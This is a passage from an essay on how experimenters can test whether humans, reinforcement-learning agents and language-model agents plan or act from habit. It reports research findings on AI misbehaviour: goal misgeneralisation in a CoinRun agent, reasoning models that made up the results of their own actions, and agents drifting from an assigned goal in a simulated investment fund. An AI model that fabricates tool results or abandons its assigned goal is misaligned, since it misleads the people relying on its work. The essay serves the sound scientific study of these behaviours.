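Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people use a mixture of a successor representation and planning. A pure successor representation would have failed the transition swap completely, and a pure planner would have done equally well in all conditions, but the human results fit neither pattern. They add that replaying remembered experiences between phases could also repair the out-of-date predictions. A person who had learned the new last step could correct the stored prediction for A₁ by thinking back over the whole path before the test.

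Passing the transition swap shows that an agent has combined facts it learned separately, but not when it combined them. If the agent is a program, an experimenter can check this by stopping all learning between the second phase and the test. If the program still chooses B₁, it must have combined the facts when it chose.

### Can a habit look like planning?

Akam, Costa and Dayan argued in 2015 that an agent can also produce the planner's pattern in the two-step task out of habit, provided its habits are sensitive to a richer description of the situation. (Dayan was an author of both papers by Daw and colleagues.) So far, the situation at the start of a trial has been the same every time: two options on a screen. But an agent might treat what happened on the previous trial as part of its situation. It could then have four habits:

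- after a win on yellow, choose left
- after a loss on yellow, choose right
- after a win on green, choose right
- after a loss on green, choose left

An agent that chose left, landed on green and won would now switch to right, as the planner does. Its choices also match the planner's in the other rows of the table. The agent could learn these habits by trial and error, because the chances of winning drift slowly. A screen that led to a win last time is probably still worth aiming for, so choosing the option that usually leads there tends to win more often.

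The devaluation results partly answer this objection. The participants tested by Gillan and colleagues had never earned anything by responding to the news that a container was full, so the four habits include no response to it. Yet the people who showed the planner's pattern were the ones who used the news. It also seems unlikely that people develop such a specific set of habits within a couple of hundred trials.

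The second half of this reply does not help with a neural network that has practised the task for millions of trials, and we know almost nothing in advance about how such a network represents its situation. A better check is to change the connections after training. The experimenter shows the agent, without any rewards, that left now usually leads to green, and then resumes the task. An agent with the four habits will keep choosing left after a win on yellow, at least until it has lost often enough to learn otherwise, whereas a planner should choose right from the first trial.

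### Do habits store values at all?

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig object to the other side of the mapping. As noted at the start, they hold that a true habit grows through repetition alone. A simple version of the idea gives each action in a situation a strength H, and updates it after every choice:

H ← H + α(c − H)

with c = 1 for the action taken and c = 0 for the others. With α at 0.1, twenty presses in a row bring the strength of pressing from 0 to about 0.88, whether or not any of them produced food. Reward matters only because it gives the animal a reason to press in the first place.

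Some of the evidence already described fits this view. Participants in the experiment by Daw and colleagues had a strong tendency to repeat their last choice, whether or not it had been rewarded. And if model-free learning doesn't produce habits, we wouldn't expect it to predict who would ignore devaluation, and it didn't.

But the data from Gillan and colleagues also fit poorly with the idea that repeating a choice regardless of reward is a sign of habit. If it were, the people who did it most should have been the least sensitive to devaluation. In the first experiment there was no relation, and in the second they were somewhat *more* sensitive. This doesn't refute the idea, since a person may also repeat a choice because they have worked out that it is the best one and see no reason to change after a single loss. But it does mean that the general tendency to repeat can't simply be read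 as a measure of habit.

This dispute has little effect on tests of whether a machine plans. A stored value and a strength built up by repetition both stay the same when the outcome loses its value, so an agent relying on either will fail the devaluation test. The dispute matters for describing what the failing agent does instead of planning. To find out, the experimenter can stop rewarding the action while still delivering the other outcomes. A stored value will then fall with each unrewarded choice, while a strength that depends only on repetition will keep growing as long as the agent keeps choosing the action.

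### Planners with the wrong model

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) point out that people who choose entirely by using a model can score as partly model-free if they have misunderstood the task.

Suppose a participant wrongly thinks that the connections change from time to time. She chooses left, lands on green and wins, and takes this as a sign that left has become the better route to green. If she now gives left a 60% chance of leading there and right a 40% chance, with green at 0.6 and yellow at 0.5, she computes

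left = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56

right = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54

and repeats her choice. The standard analysis counts this as model-free, although she has worked out the consequences of both options and chosen the better one by her own lights. The 61% that Daw and colleagues found for model-free control may therefore include some planning with a mistaken model, and nobody can tell how much from the repeat rates alone. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* likewise warns that current experiments sometimes misjudge how far an agent relies on each strategy.

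As precautions, Daw and colleagues told participants that the connections would stay fixed and gave them 50 practice trials, and Gillan and colleagues admitted only people who correctly answered all seven questions about the instructions. Neither measure shows what someone believes about the connections on the hundredth trial. An experimenter can find out by occasionally interrupting the task and asking the agent to predict which screen will follow each option. The experimenter can then calculate what a planner with those beliefs would have chosen.

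## Testing agents trained by reward

For many artificial agents, an experimenter cannot devalue an outcome by changing the reward function, the part of the training program that scores each result. The training algorithm uses the score to adjust the weights of the network that chooses the actions, but the network never receives the score itself. If the experimenter sets the reward for a pellet to zero after training ends, the network will choose exactly as before, even if it plans every move.

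The experimenter could switch training back on. Schulz and Scheuber describe two ways to devalue an outcome. The experimenter can set its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or tell the agent about the change. As with rats, the lever has to be absent from the separate phase, or training will weaken pressing directly. But a network uses many of the same weights in every situation, so training it to avoid pellets may also change what it does at the lever, even if it has not learned what the lever produces. A second action that earns a different outcome helps to detect such side effects, since they should often disturb both actions.

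### Getting the news to the agent

Some agents receive their current goal as part of their input, for example as a code for a location in a maze. The experimenter can then devalue one location by switching to the code for another. If the agent changes course, the code influences its choices. But an agent that has practised with both codes may have a habit for each, such as heading for the bottom right whenever the code is red. The agent gives better evidence of planning if it finds its way to a location that was never a goal in training.

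Other agents receive each reward as an input on the next step. An experimenter can fix the weights of such an agent and still let it learn, within an episode, that pellets have become worthless. Passing the test shows that recent rewards influence the agent's choices, but training may have given it a fixed rule for reacting to them.

A few agents store the values of outcomes in a separate component. The simplest case is a successor representation, which keeps predictions of future states separate from their values. The experimenter can retrain the value component alone. If the agent then passes the test, its choices depend on that component, which was already clear from the design. A failure is more interesting, because it may mean that the outcome lies further ahead than the agent searches.

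| Way of devaluing | What a pass shows | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the goal code in the input | the choice depends on the code | a separate habit for each code |
| Let the agent observe the new reward in an episode | the choice depends on recent rewards | a trained rule for reacting to rewards |
| Retrain only the value component | the choice depends on that component | stored predictions, with no search |

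### Model-free training, model-based choices

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which has a short-term memory because some of its activity carries over from each step to the next. At every step, the network received its last action and the reward it had just earned. Over many short episodes, a standard model-free algorithm adjusted the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

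The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new episodes. Only its short-term activity could now change, and they reset this at the start of each episode. The network still learned, within each episode, which options were yielding reward.

One task was a version of the two-step task. Each first choice led to its usual screen 75% of the time. One screen gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the screen with the higher rate varied at random between episodes. The option that usually leads to the good screen is therefore rewarded 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, against 30% for the other option, so an agent can get more reward by taking the transitions into account. The network showed the planner's pattern of repeating and switching. Without the reward input, it performed at chance.

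A model-free algorithm can produce choices that look model-based, because the algorithm only determines how the weights change during training, while the kind of control depends on how the network uses those weights when it chooses. If predicting consequences earns more reward, training will strengthen the connections that predict them. Natural selection similarly produced animals that plan, although it has no foresight. Conversely, the Dyna algorithm uses a model to train an agent that only looks up scores when it chooses. An experimenter therefore can't tell which kind of control an agent uses from its training algorithm.

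The network's choices also don't show whether it plans. The links between options and screens were the same in every episode, so the network could have learned the four habits that Akam, Costa and Dayan describe, such as "after a win on yellow, choose left". Wang and colleagues suspect that their network works this way.

Another of their experiments shows how much such a rule can achieve. In each episode, the network chose five times among eleven options. Nine gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1. The eleventh option's reward also identified the option worth 5, so that a reward of 0.2, for example, meant option two. Trying the other ten options one by one until finding the one worth 5, and then repeating it, yields an average total of about 11. Starting with the eleventh yields about 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. The trained network started with the eleventh option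 and then chose the option worth 5 every time.

A person who did this on first hearing the rules would be giving up money now because they foresaw a larger gain. But the network had already been trained on the task, and the informative option was always number eleven, so it needed only the rule "start with eleven, then choose the option indicated by its payment".

If outcomes never change value during training, the network has no reason to learn to use the information about value that it gets in a devaluation test. If they do change, it may learn a fixed response to each change. One solution is to train the network on some combinations of facts and test it on others. Suppose there are ten levers and ten foods, paired differently in every episode. The network first finds out which lever gives which food. Then, with the levers absent, it samples the foods and finds that one has become worthless.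 Finally, the levers return, and no food arrives whatever the network does.

Of the 100 ways to pair a lever with the food that goes bad, the experimenter could use 80 in training and keep 20 for the test. A network that had memorised a response to each training pairing would have no response to the other 20. If a network still avoids the lever that produces the bad food, it has a general method for combining what a lever produces with what that product is worth, at least for tasks of this kind.

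A general method of this sort can still depend on assumptions from training. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of options where a high chance of winning on one always meant a low chance on the other. These networks did worse than others when the two chances were independent. Similarly, a network trained only on cases where one food goes bad at a time might respond strangely if two did.

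### Removing the part that plans

Wang and colleagues' network has no separate planning part that a researcher could switch off. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues' *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023) describes an agent built from two recurrent networks of the same size, with the same inputs. The control network chooses the actions. Training rewards it for good results but penalises it for departing from what the default network would have done. The default network learns by imitating the control network, not directly from reward, and noise added to its weights during training pushes it to stay simple.

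In one experiment, the agent moved through a grid of four rooms, and a code in its input gave the location of its goal. The goal was in the top left corner in 90% of training episodes and in the bottom right corner in the rest. After training, the complete agent went to the location given by the code. When the researchers removed the control network and let the default network choose, the agent always went to the top left. The default network received the same code as the control network but had learned to disregard it.

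The researchers also used a two-step task that is harder to solve with the four habits. The links between options and screens sometimes reversed, and the agent received an input indicating which links currently held. With suitable settings, the control network showed the planner's pattern and the default network showed the model-free one. Removing the control network shifted the agent's behaviour away from the planner's pattern. This division of labour resulted from training, but the researchers had supplied the two networks and the pressure that made one of them simpler. The patterns were mixed in most of the settings they tried.

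The two-step result alone doesn't prove that the control network looks ahead, because a network with a reliable input showing the current links could still use habits that depend on that input. Moskovitz and colleagues say that a later study by Wang's group demonstrated genuinely model-based computation in recurrent networks under similar conditions.

Another test, called contingency degradation, is closer to the rat experiments. Pressing a lever had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, and an alternative called "leisure" always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped earning anything, while leisure still earned 0.1. The longer the agent had trained, the more it kept pressing after the change. Removing the default network's influence reduced this effect.

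By the definition used for rats, this is extinction, because the reward after a press disappeared instead of staying as likely as before. A second version was a real omission schedule, since leisure now earned an extra reward of 1 half the time and pressing cancelled it. In both versions, the researchers kept training the weights for 750 trials after the change, so the results measure how fast new training overcomes old training. They don't show whether the agent could have combined the new information with what it had already learned, because testing that would require fixed weights.

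### The coin that moved

Developers sometimes run something like a devaluation test by accident. In a well-known case reported in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

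This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. The end of the level had been worth reaching because the coin was there, and it lost that value when the coin moved. The agent still ran there, much as Moskovitz and colleagues' agent headed for the usual corner after losing its control network.

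A habit of running right would explain this, but so would a plan to reach the end of the level. The coin was always at the end during training, so training didn't favour either one as a goal. The agent may also have failed to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

This test lacks the usual check that the outcome has lost its value *to the agent*. Moving the coin made the end of the level worthless by the developers' standard, but the agent's weights were fixed and it had no way to learn from the game that its score had changed.

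Further tests could separate these explanations. The experimenter could start the character on the right and put the end of the level on the left. An agent that has the goal of reaching the end should go left, while one with a habit of running right should still run right. To test whether the agent recognises the coin, the experimenter could offer two equally long routes to the end, with a coin on only one. An agent that chooses between them at random either doesn't recognise the coin or has no preference for it, and examining the inside of the network may help to tell which.

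Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, mention goal misgeneralisation as a reason to study how networks plan and represent their objectives. Schulz and Scheuber have a more general reason for examining an agent's internal workings. Devaluation tasks are simple enough for an agent to solve in many ways, so behaviour alone does little to narrow down the mechanism.

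### Finding plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a player who doesn't look ahead can make the level unsolvable by pushing a box into a corner that has no target.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with a model-free algorithm. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a search procedure, but it competed with agents that had both. It also solved more levels when it had time to process the starting position before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues put the improvement at 4.7% for six extra processing steps. Guez and colleagues concluded that the network plans, but a large stock of good habits might conceivably produce the same behaviour.

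In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked directly for plans inside an agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained a network of the same design, which has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

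To find out what the network represented, they used *linear probes*, simple programs that learn to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square on the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would later step onto the square and from which direction it would next do so. These predictions cover the rest of the episode, far beyond the next move.

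A probe might appear to detect a plan in the network's activity when it is instead computing the solution from the board. To check for this, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the board alone. The probes trained on the network's activity did far better, even though each used the activity at only one square and had only 160 parameters.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, the decoded routes became better predictions of its eventual actions. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also give examples in which walls appeared or disappeared during a level and the network adapted its plan. These examples are particularly relevant to the combination condition because the facts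 changed while the goal stayed the same, but they are individual cases without a success rate.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns findings of this kind into a checklist for emergent planning. Among other things, an agent must predict several steps ahead and revise its plan when the planned route is impossible or worse than another.

### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plan and watched what the agent did. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which a box had a short and a long route to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter option. The researchers then changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They counted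 the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

| Layer changed | Player takes long path | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

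The random controls varied widely between sets of directions, but nearly all their averages were far below those for the real changes. The weakest case was the box's route in the first layer. Overall, the results are good evidence that the decoded plan helps produce the behaviour.

Taufeeque and colleagues did similar work on levels that a player can't solve greedily. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing what this probe read redirected the box in 49% of cases on average, and in 82.5% if any of the three alternative directions counted. A probe for the player's own movements was also fairly accurate, but changing what it read altered the player's action only 7% of the time on average. An experimenter who had only decoded the player's path could easily have mistaken it for a major cause of the player's moves.

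The network tended to resist changes to its plan that would have pushed a box into a hopeless position. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. It appears to be evaluating its plans, but the researchers suggest it behaved this way because they changed the plan at one square and left contradictory information at the others.

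The agent also sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible push. The decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent seems to use them as extra time to plan.

### Does the network compare its plans?

Bush and colleagues think the network evaluates competing routes, because in some examples it abandons a bad one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number representing how good each plan was and didn't find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and select the one with the highest value.

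A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's connections directly and partly explains how both could be right. The network's activity is organised in *channels*, each of which works like a map of the board. In some channels, high activity at a square means that a box there will go in a particular direction, such as right. Some connections extend these routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. These connections encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned transition model.

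At an obstacle, the activity becomes negative. This negative activity spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, which lets another route grow. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The network can thus discard bad routes without scoring each complete plan.

When the researchers erased what the 59 route-carrying channels had stored from earlier steps, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The researchers found similar structures in four other networks trained from different starting points.

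Carrying a plan from one move to the next may also save computation within each move. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), Sokoban agents with memory that persists between moves performed best with two to four layers. Agents without it benefited from more layers, and with a large computing budget they were still improving at sixteen layers.

These studies are strong evidence that model-free training can produce an agent that plans. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, though, they are mainly evidence of belief. The network represents where a push would lead, and it changes course when a route is blocked. None of the experiments described here made a target worthless, so they don't show whether the network would then stop planning routes to it.

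An experimenter could fill this gap by training a new agent on levels with more coloured targets than boxes, varying what each colour is worth from episode to episode and including the current values in the input. The test would use combinations of values that never occurred in training, and the experimenter would decode the agent's plan before the first push. If the plan leaves out a target whose colour is now worthless, and restoring the old route to it in the network's activity makes the agent push a box there after all, then the change in value altered the agent's behaviour by altering its plan. Erasing the target from the network's activity wouldn't fill the gap, because the network would then represent an ordinary square there, which changes something like a belief about the board rather than the target's value.

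## Testing language-model agents

An experimenter can tell a language model in a sentence that a target has become worthless, but would have to build a Sokoban network an input for that information. The sentence also gives the model a hint about how to respond to the change. The experimenter therefore has to decide how the agent will find out about the change, as well as where it will learn the action.

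### Four possible designs

A language-model agent can learn an action in its context or in its weights. It can then read a statement of the change or find out about it from the results of its tool calls.

| Where the agent learns the action | Change stated | Change experienced |
|---|---|---|
| in context | the text contains every fact the agent needs | the agent must infer the change from results, but has no trained tendency to overcome |
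| in the weights | the agent must let a message override a trained tendency | the agent must infer the change and override a trained tendency |

Training the action into the weights and letting the agent discover the change comes closest to the rat experiments. But training by reward strengthens the tool calls that earn reward without necessarily teaching the model to predict what each call returns. An agent could reach the test with a strong tendency to call a tool but no stored knowledge of what the tool produces, and it would then fail for the same reason as a rat that had never learned what the lever does. The experimenter can check for this knowledge by asking a separate copy of the trained agent, in a new conversation, which tool produces what. A right answer rules out missing knowledge as the reason for a failure, though a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

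### Being told and finding out

Suppose an agent has been earning red tickets and then reads that red tickets are now worthless. It may stop earning them because it takes the sentence as an instruction. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and there is little reason to mention the tickets except to get the agent to stop. Even if the agent combines the news with what it knows about its tools, it has little left to work out, because the sentence already names the outcome and gives its new value.

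Suppose the agent takes a red ticket to a shop and gets nothing for it. Nobody has told the agent that the ticket is worthless or that this matters, so it has to draw that conclusion from the result and apply it later, when it chooses what to earn. A rat that falls ill after eating pellets is in a similar position. Passing the test is therefore better evidence of planning when the agent has discovered for itself that a prize is worthless than when someone has told it so.

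The difference between telling an agent about a change and letting it discover the change is one of degree, because a language model also reads its tools' results as text. If the shop replied "this ticket is worthless", the experimenter would still be telling the agent about the change. With a reply such as "items received: 0", the agent has to infer that the ticket is worthless.

Stated changes are still useful because they make a failure more informative. If an agent reads that red tickets are worthless and keeps earning them, there is little doubt that it received the information about their new value. It makes sense to run both versions, because an agent that passes only the stated one can probably use information about value but has trouble extracting it from experience.

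### A tool whose product loses its value

In a hypothetical devaluation test, an agent has to get as many pages of a manuscript translated as it can. It can make one tool call per turn. The "sort photos" tool sometimes earns a red ticket, and the "tag recordings" tool sometimes earns a blue one. A shop exchanges a ticket of either colour for one translated page.

1. *Training.* The agent earns tickets with both tools and spends them. For the first 20 turns the experimenter makes it alternate, so that it learns about both.
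2. *Devaluation.* The two earning tools disappear. The agent gets five tickets of each colour and spends them at the shop. Blue tickets buy pages as before, but each red one returns "pages added: 0".
3. *Check.* The agent repeatedly chooses between a free red ticket and a free blue one. It should take the blue.
4. *Test.* The earning tools return for 20 turns and the shop closes. The agent knows that the shop will reopen later, so blue tickets are still worth earning, but it doesn't see what any call earns until the test is over.

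The experimenter calculates the same score as for rats and compares it with the score at the end of training. If an agent only kept a running value for each tool, its choices would not change, because it never called either tool while red tickets were failing. The experimenter should vary which tool earns which colour, which colour loses its value, and the order in which the instructions list the tools. In the stated version, a sentence about red tickets replaces the second step.

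The manuscript gives the tickets a value that they can lose. Without it, an agent might collect red tickets only because someone had asked it to, and it would have no reason to stop when the shop refused them.

### A tool whose result arrives anyway

A test of contingency degradation could have an agent keep a log at a harbour. Each complete entry needs a tide reading and a wind reading. The agent has 20 turns, and on each one it can request either reading, with a 50% chance of getting it. If it alternates, it can expect five of each.

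Then tide readings also start to arrive on half of the turns when the agent doesn't request one. The contingency between requesting a tide reading and getting one drops from 0.5 (0.5 − 0) to zero (0.5 − 0.5), while the contingency for wind readings stays at 0.5. The agent should now request a wind reading on every turn, which gets it about ten readings of each kind. If it keeps alternating, it still gets about ten tide readings but only five wind readings, so it ends up with half as many entries.

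The experimenter can prevent learning by trial and error during the test by separating the two phases, as suggested for the lever. The agent gets free tide readings only while both request tools are missing, and it gets no readings during the test. It should know that the readings are only delayed, or it may conclude that the tools are broken. In the version where the change is stated, the agent reads that tide readings now arrive automatically.

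A limited search turned up no published contingency-degradation test on a language-model agent. The experiments that do exist mostly change rewards, paths or goals.

### GPT-3 on the two-step task

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a version of the two-step task in which spaceships led to planets where aliens handed over treasure or junk. They ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each, adding every choice and result to the model's prompt.

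After a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of spaceship if it had found treasure, and more likely to repeat it if it had found junk. A planner would show this pattern, and Binz and Schulz conclude that GPT-3 used a model-based approach. GPT-3 had very little time in twenty rounds to learn any of the four habits that can imitate planning, although it might have picked up a suitable pattern from its training text. A successor representation would also produce these choices.

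GPT-3 did much worse when it had to use a stated causal relation. Binz and Schulz described wine casks containing substances A, B and C. In one version, A causes both B and C, so adding B by hand shouldn't affect C. In the other, B causes A, which causes C, so adding B should make C more likely. GPT-3 made the same predictions in both versions. Like the harbour task, this one requires a model to distinguish what an action causes from what merely tends to accompany it, but it doesn't involve getting a reward.

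The same study points to a possible source of habit-like behaviour in language models. In a game with two options and variable payouts, GPT-3 tended to pick the option it had seen more often, even without a good reason. Binz and Schulz suggest that this comes partly from learning to predict text, because a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again. This tendency is close to what Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig mean by a habit. So an action learned only in context, without further training of the weights, may still be hard to drop.

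### Swapped rewards and paths

Ida Momennejad led the experiments that distinguished successor learning from planning in people, and later adapted them for language models. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models. In the simplest version of the test, the model reads about a lobby with two doors. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains $50, so room 2 is the better choice.

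In reward revaluation, the model reads that it is dropped into room 3, goes on to room 5 and finds $100 there. In transition revaluation, it reads that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Both changes make room 1 the better choice from the lobby. The table gives mean scores for four of the models across mazes of various shapes and sizes, where 1 is the best possible score. The last column covers cases where a change in reward requires a new policy, as when people in the castle task had to revise a later choice as well as the first.

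| Model | No change | Rewards changed | Paths changed | New policy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Claude 1 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

GPT-4 did about as well after rewards or paths changed as before, so sticking to old choices is unlikely to explain most of its errors. It did badly only when it needed a new policy. A successor representation would also fail in that case, but it would fail when the paths changed too, and GPT-4's score didn't fall in that condition. The averages are hard to interpret, though, because scores depended heavily on which maze went with which condition.

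The researchers conclude that these models had no general ability to plan. Their best evidence comes from larger mazes with clusters of rooms. For small mazes, the prompt listed every route, so after a change the model only had to alter one step. For the larger mazes, the prompt listed only the connections between neighbouring rooms, and the models had to assemble the routes themselves. They invented doors, took detours and went round in circles. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a room one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others. Yet the models could list the individual connections quite well, so they apparently had the information they needed but couldn't combine it into a route.

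A model that did well on these prompts still wouldn't have passed a test like the one for rats. The people in the original experiments learned the maze step by step from pictures, whereas the models read a story about it. The story also ends by asking which room leads to more money. This question cues the model to compare the rooms again, and a rat in front of a lever gets no such cue.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) returned to the two-step task with a much larger set of 35 models, again without further training. GPT-4's choices looked significantly more model-based than the average person's. Larger models generally scored higher on this measure, while the amount of training data made no clear difference.

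GPT-4 outperformed people on the two-step task but got lost in a maze. A high score on the first doesn't guarantee success on the second, because an agent can do well on the two-step task by remembering where each of two options usually leads, while finding a route through an unfamiliar maze requires joining many separate connections. The two studies also used different prompts, which can have a large effect on a language model's behaviour.

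Coda-Forno and colleagues tested five models with an added instruction either to break the problem into steps or to identify the relevant principles before answering. The first instruction raised the model-based score by 65% on average and the second by 119%. The weights were the same with and without the instructions, so a low score can mean that a model isn't using an ability it has.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

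Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues measured this kind of shortfall directly in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from the psychologists' sense, because an agent could score perfectly by following a very effective habit.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. In a separate task it only has to estimate the height of a block, which shows how accurate it can be. The researchers used those estimation errors to calculate how tall a tower the model would build if it took the same care in the larger task. The score is

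(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, a model making full use of its abilities would average 18 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 3 cm, so it scores 0.5. Dividing by the possible gain keeps a model with limited abilities from scoring low when it uses them fully.

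Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities, especially on tasks that required gathering information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Other models, trained to reason at length, were difficult to test systematically because they often made up the results of their own actions.

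Like the animals that Balleine and Dezfouli describe, an agent might fail a devaluation test even if it can say which tool earns red tickets and knows that the tickets buy nothing. An experimenter should therefore test each piece of knowledge separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with block heights.

They also tried something close to a stated devaluation by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Its performance on the tower task fell. The model's effort could depend on what the result is worth, but it could equally have interpreted the remark as permission to be careless. A task with only one goal can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would use two towers for two customers, only one of whom had cancelled, since a general drop in effort should affect both towers.

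Everitt and colleagues also count how many times a model measures a block when it can stop at any time. They point out that a long series of measurements may reflect either careful work or mere repetition, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. This problem can affect any test that counts tool calls. In a devaluation test, a model stuck in such a loop could look habitual or goal-directed depending on which tool it called first, so many short tests are safer than one long one.

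### When the goal switches

A model that repeats itself might also have trouble when its goal changes partway through a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The instructions told the agent to maximise profit first, as a temporary step towards that goal, and to switch once the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to use a tool to find out when the fund had reached that size. By then, more than 95% of its portfolio was in profitable, high-emission stocks.

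These stocks had been worth buying and now they weren't, so the switch works somewhat like a devaluation. The researchers measured how far the old behaviour persisted over the next ten steps, each one quarter of trading. *Drift through action* is how much less of its budget the switched agent puts into low-emission stocks than an agent that had the low-emission goal from the start. If the comparison agent invests 80% and the switched agent 60%, the drift is 0.2. *Drift through inaction* is the extra share of the portfolio still in high-emission stocks at the end.

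| Model | What happened after the switch |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no drift through action in 240 runs; slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | almost no drift through action, but more drift through inaction after longer temporary phases |
| GPT-4o | substantial drift, increasing with the length of the temporary phase |
| GPT-4o mini | substantial drift after only 16 steps of pursuing profit |

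The table's description of Haiku applies to runs without outside pressure. In other runs, the agent also received messages after the switch that argued for profit, and drift was generally worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly kept to its goal even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, when the conversation exceeded 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more the old behaviour persisted, which resembles the effect of long training that Adams reported in rats. Text length alone doesn't seem to explain this, because drift was mostly much lower when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same total length. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift grew with the number of these strings, as if the agent were copying the pattern of its past replies. But most of the relevant correlations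 weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

They also swapped the agents' histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet after the temporary phase than when it continued its own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never drifted through action before, did so when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either, but the method would be useful for devaluation tests. If an agent keeps calling a tool only when the conversation contains a long run of such calls, the tendency probably comes from the context.

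The persistence may not be a habit. The agent might not have noticed that the fund had reached its target, or it might have adopted profit as its goal, in which case buying profitable stocks was still goal-directed. At the end of the runs that combined a switch with pressure, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with the original one, but GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. An agent that says it is pursuing profit is like a rat that still likes the pellets, because in both cases the devaluation hasn't worked. But the agent may only have inferred its goal from the record of its purchases.

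Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in a different way. It bought the right stocks after the goal changed, so it had apparently detected the change, but it didn't apply the new goal to the stocks it already held and failed to sell them. A habit of buying the old stocks doesn't explain this, because the agent had stopped buying them.

Successful switching is also limited evidence of planning, because the instructions described the switch in advance and included an order to sell high-emission stocks afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have succeeded by checking the size of the fund and then following the second half of its instructions. The test would be stronger if the experimenter left out the order to sell and let the agent discover during the simulation that a company whose stock it had always bought as clean was now a heavy polluter.

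### Newer models

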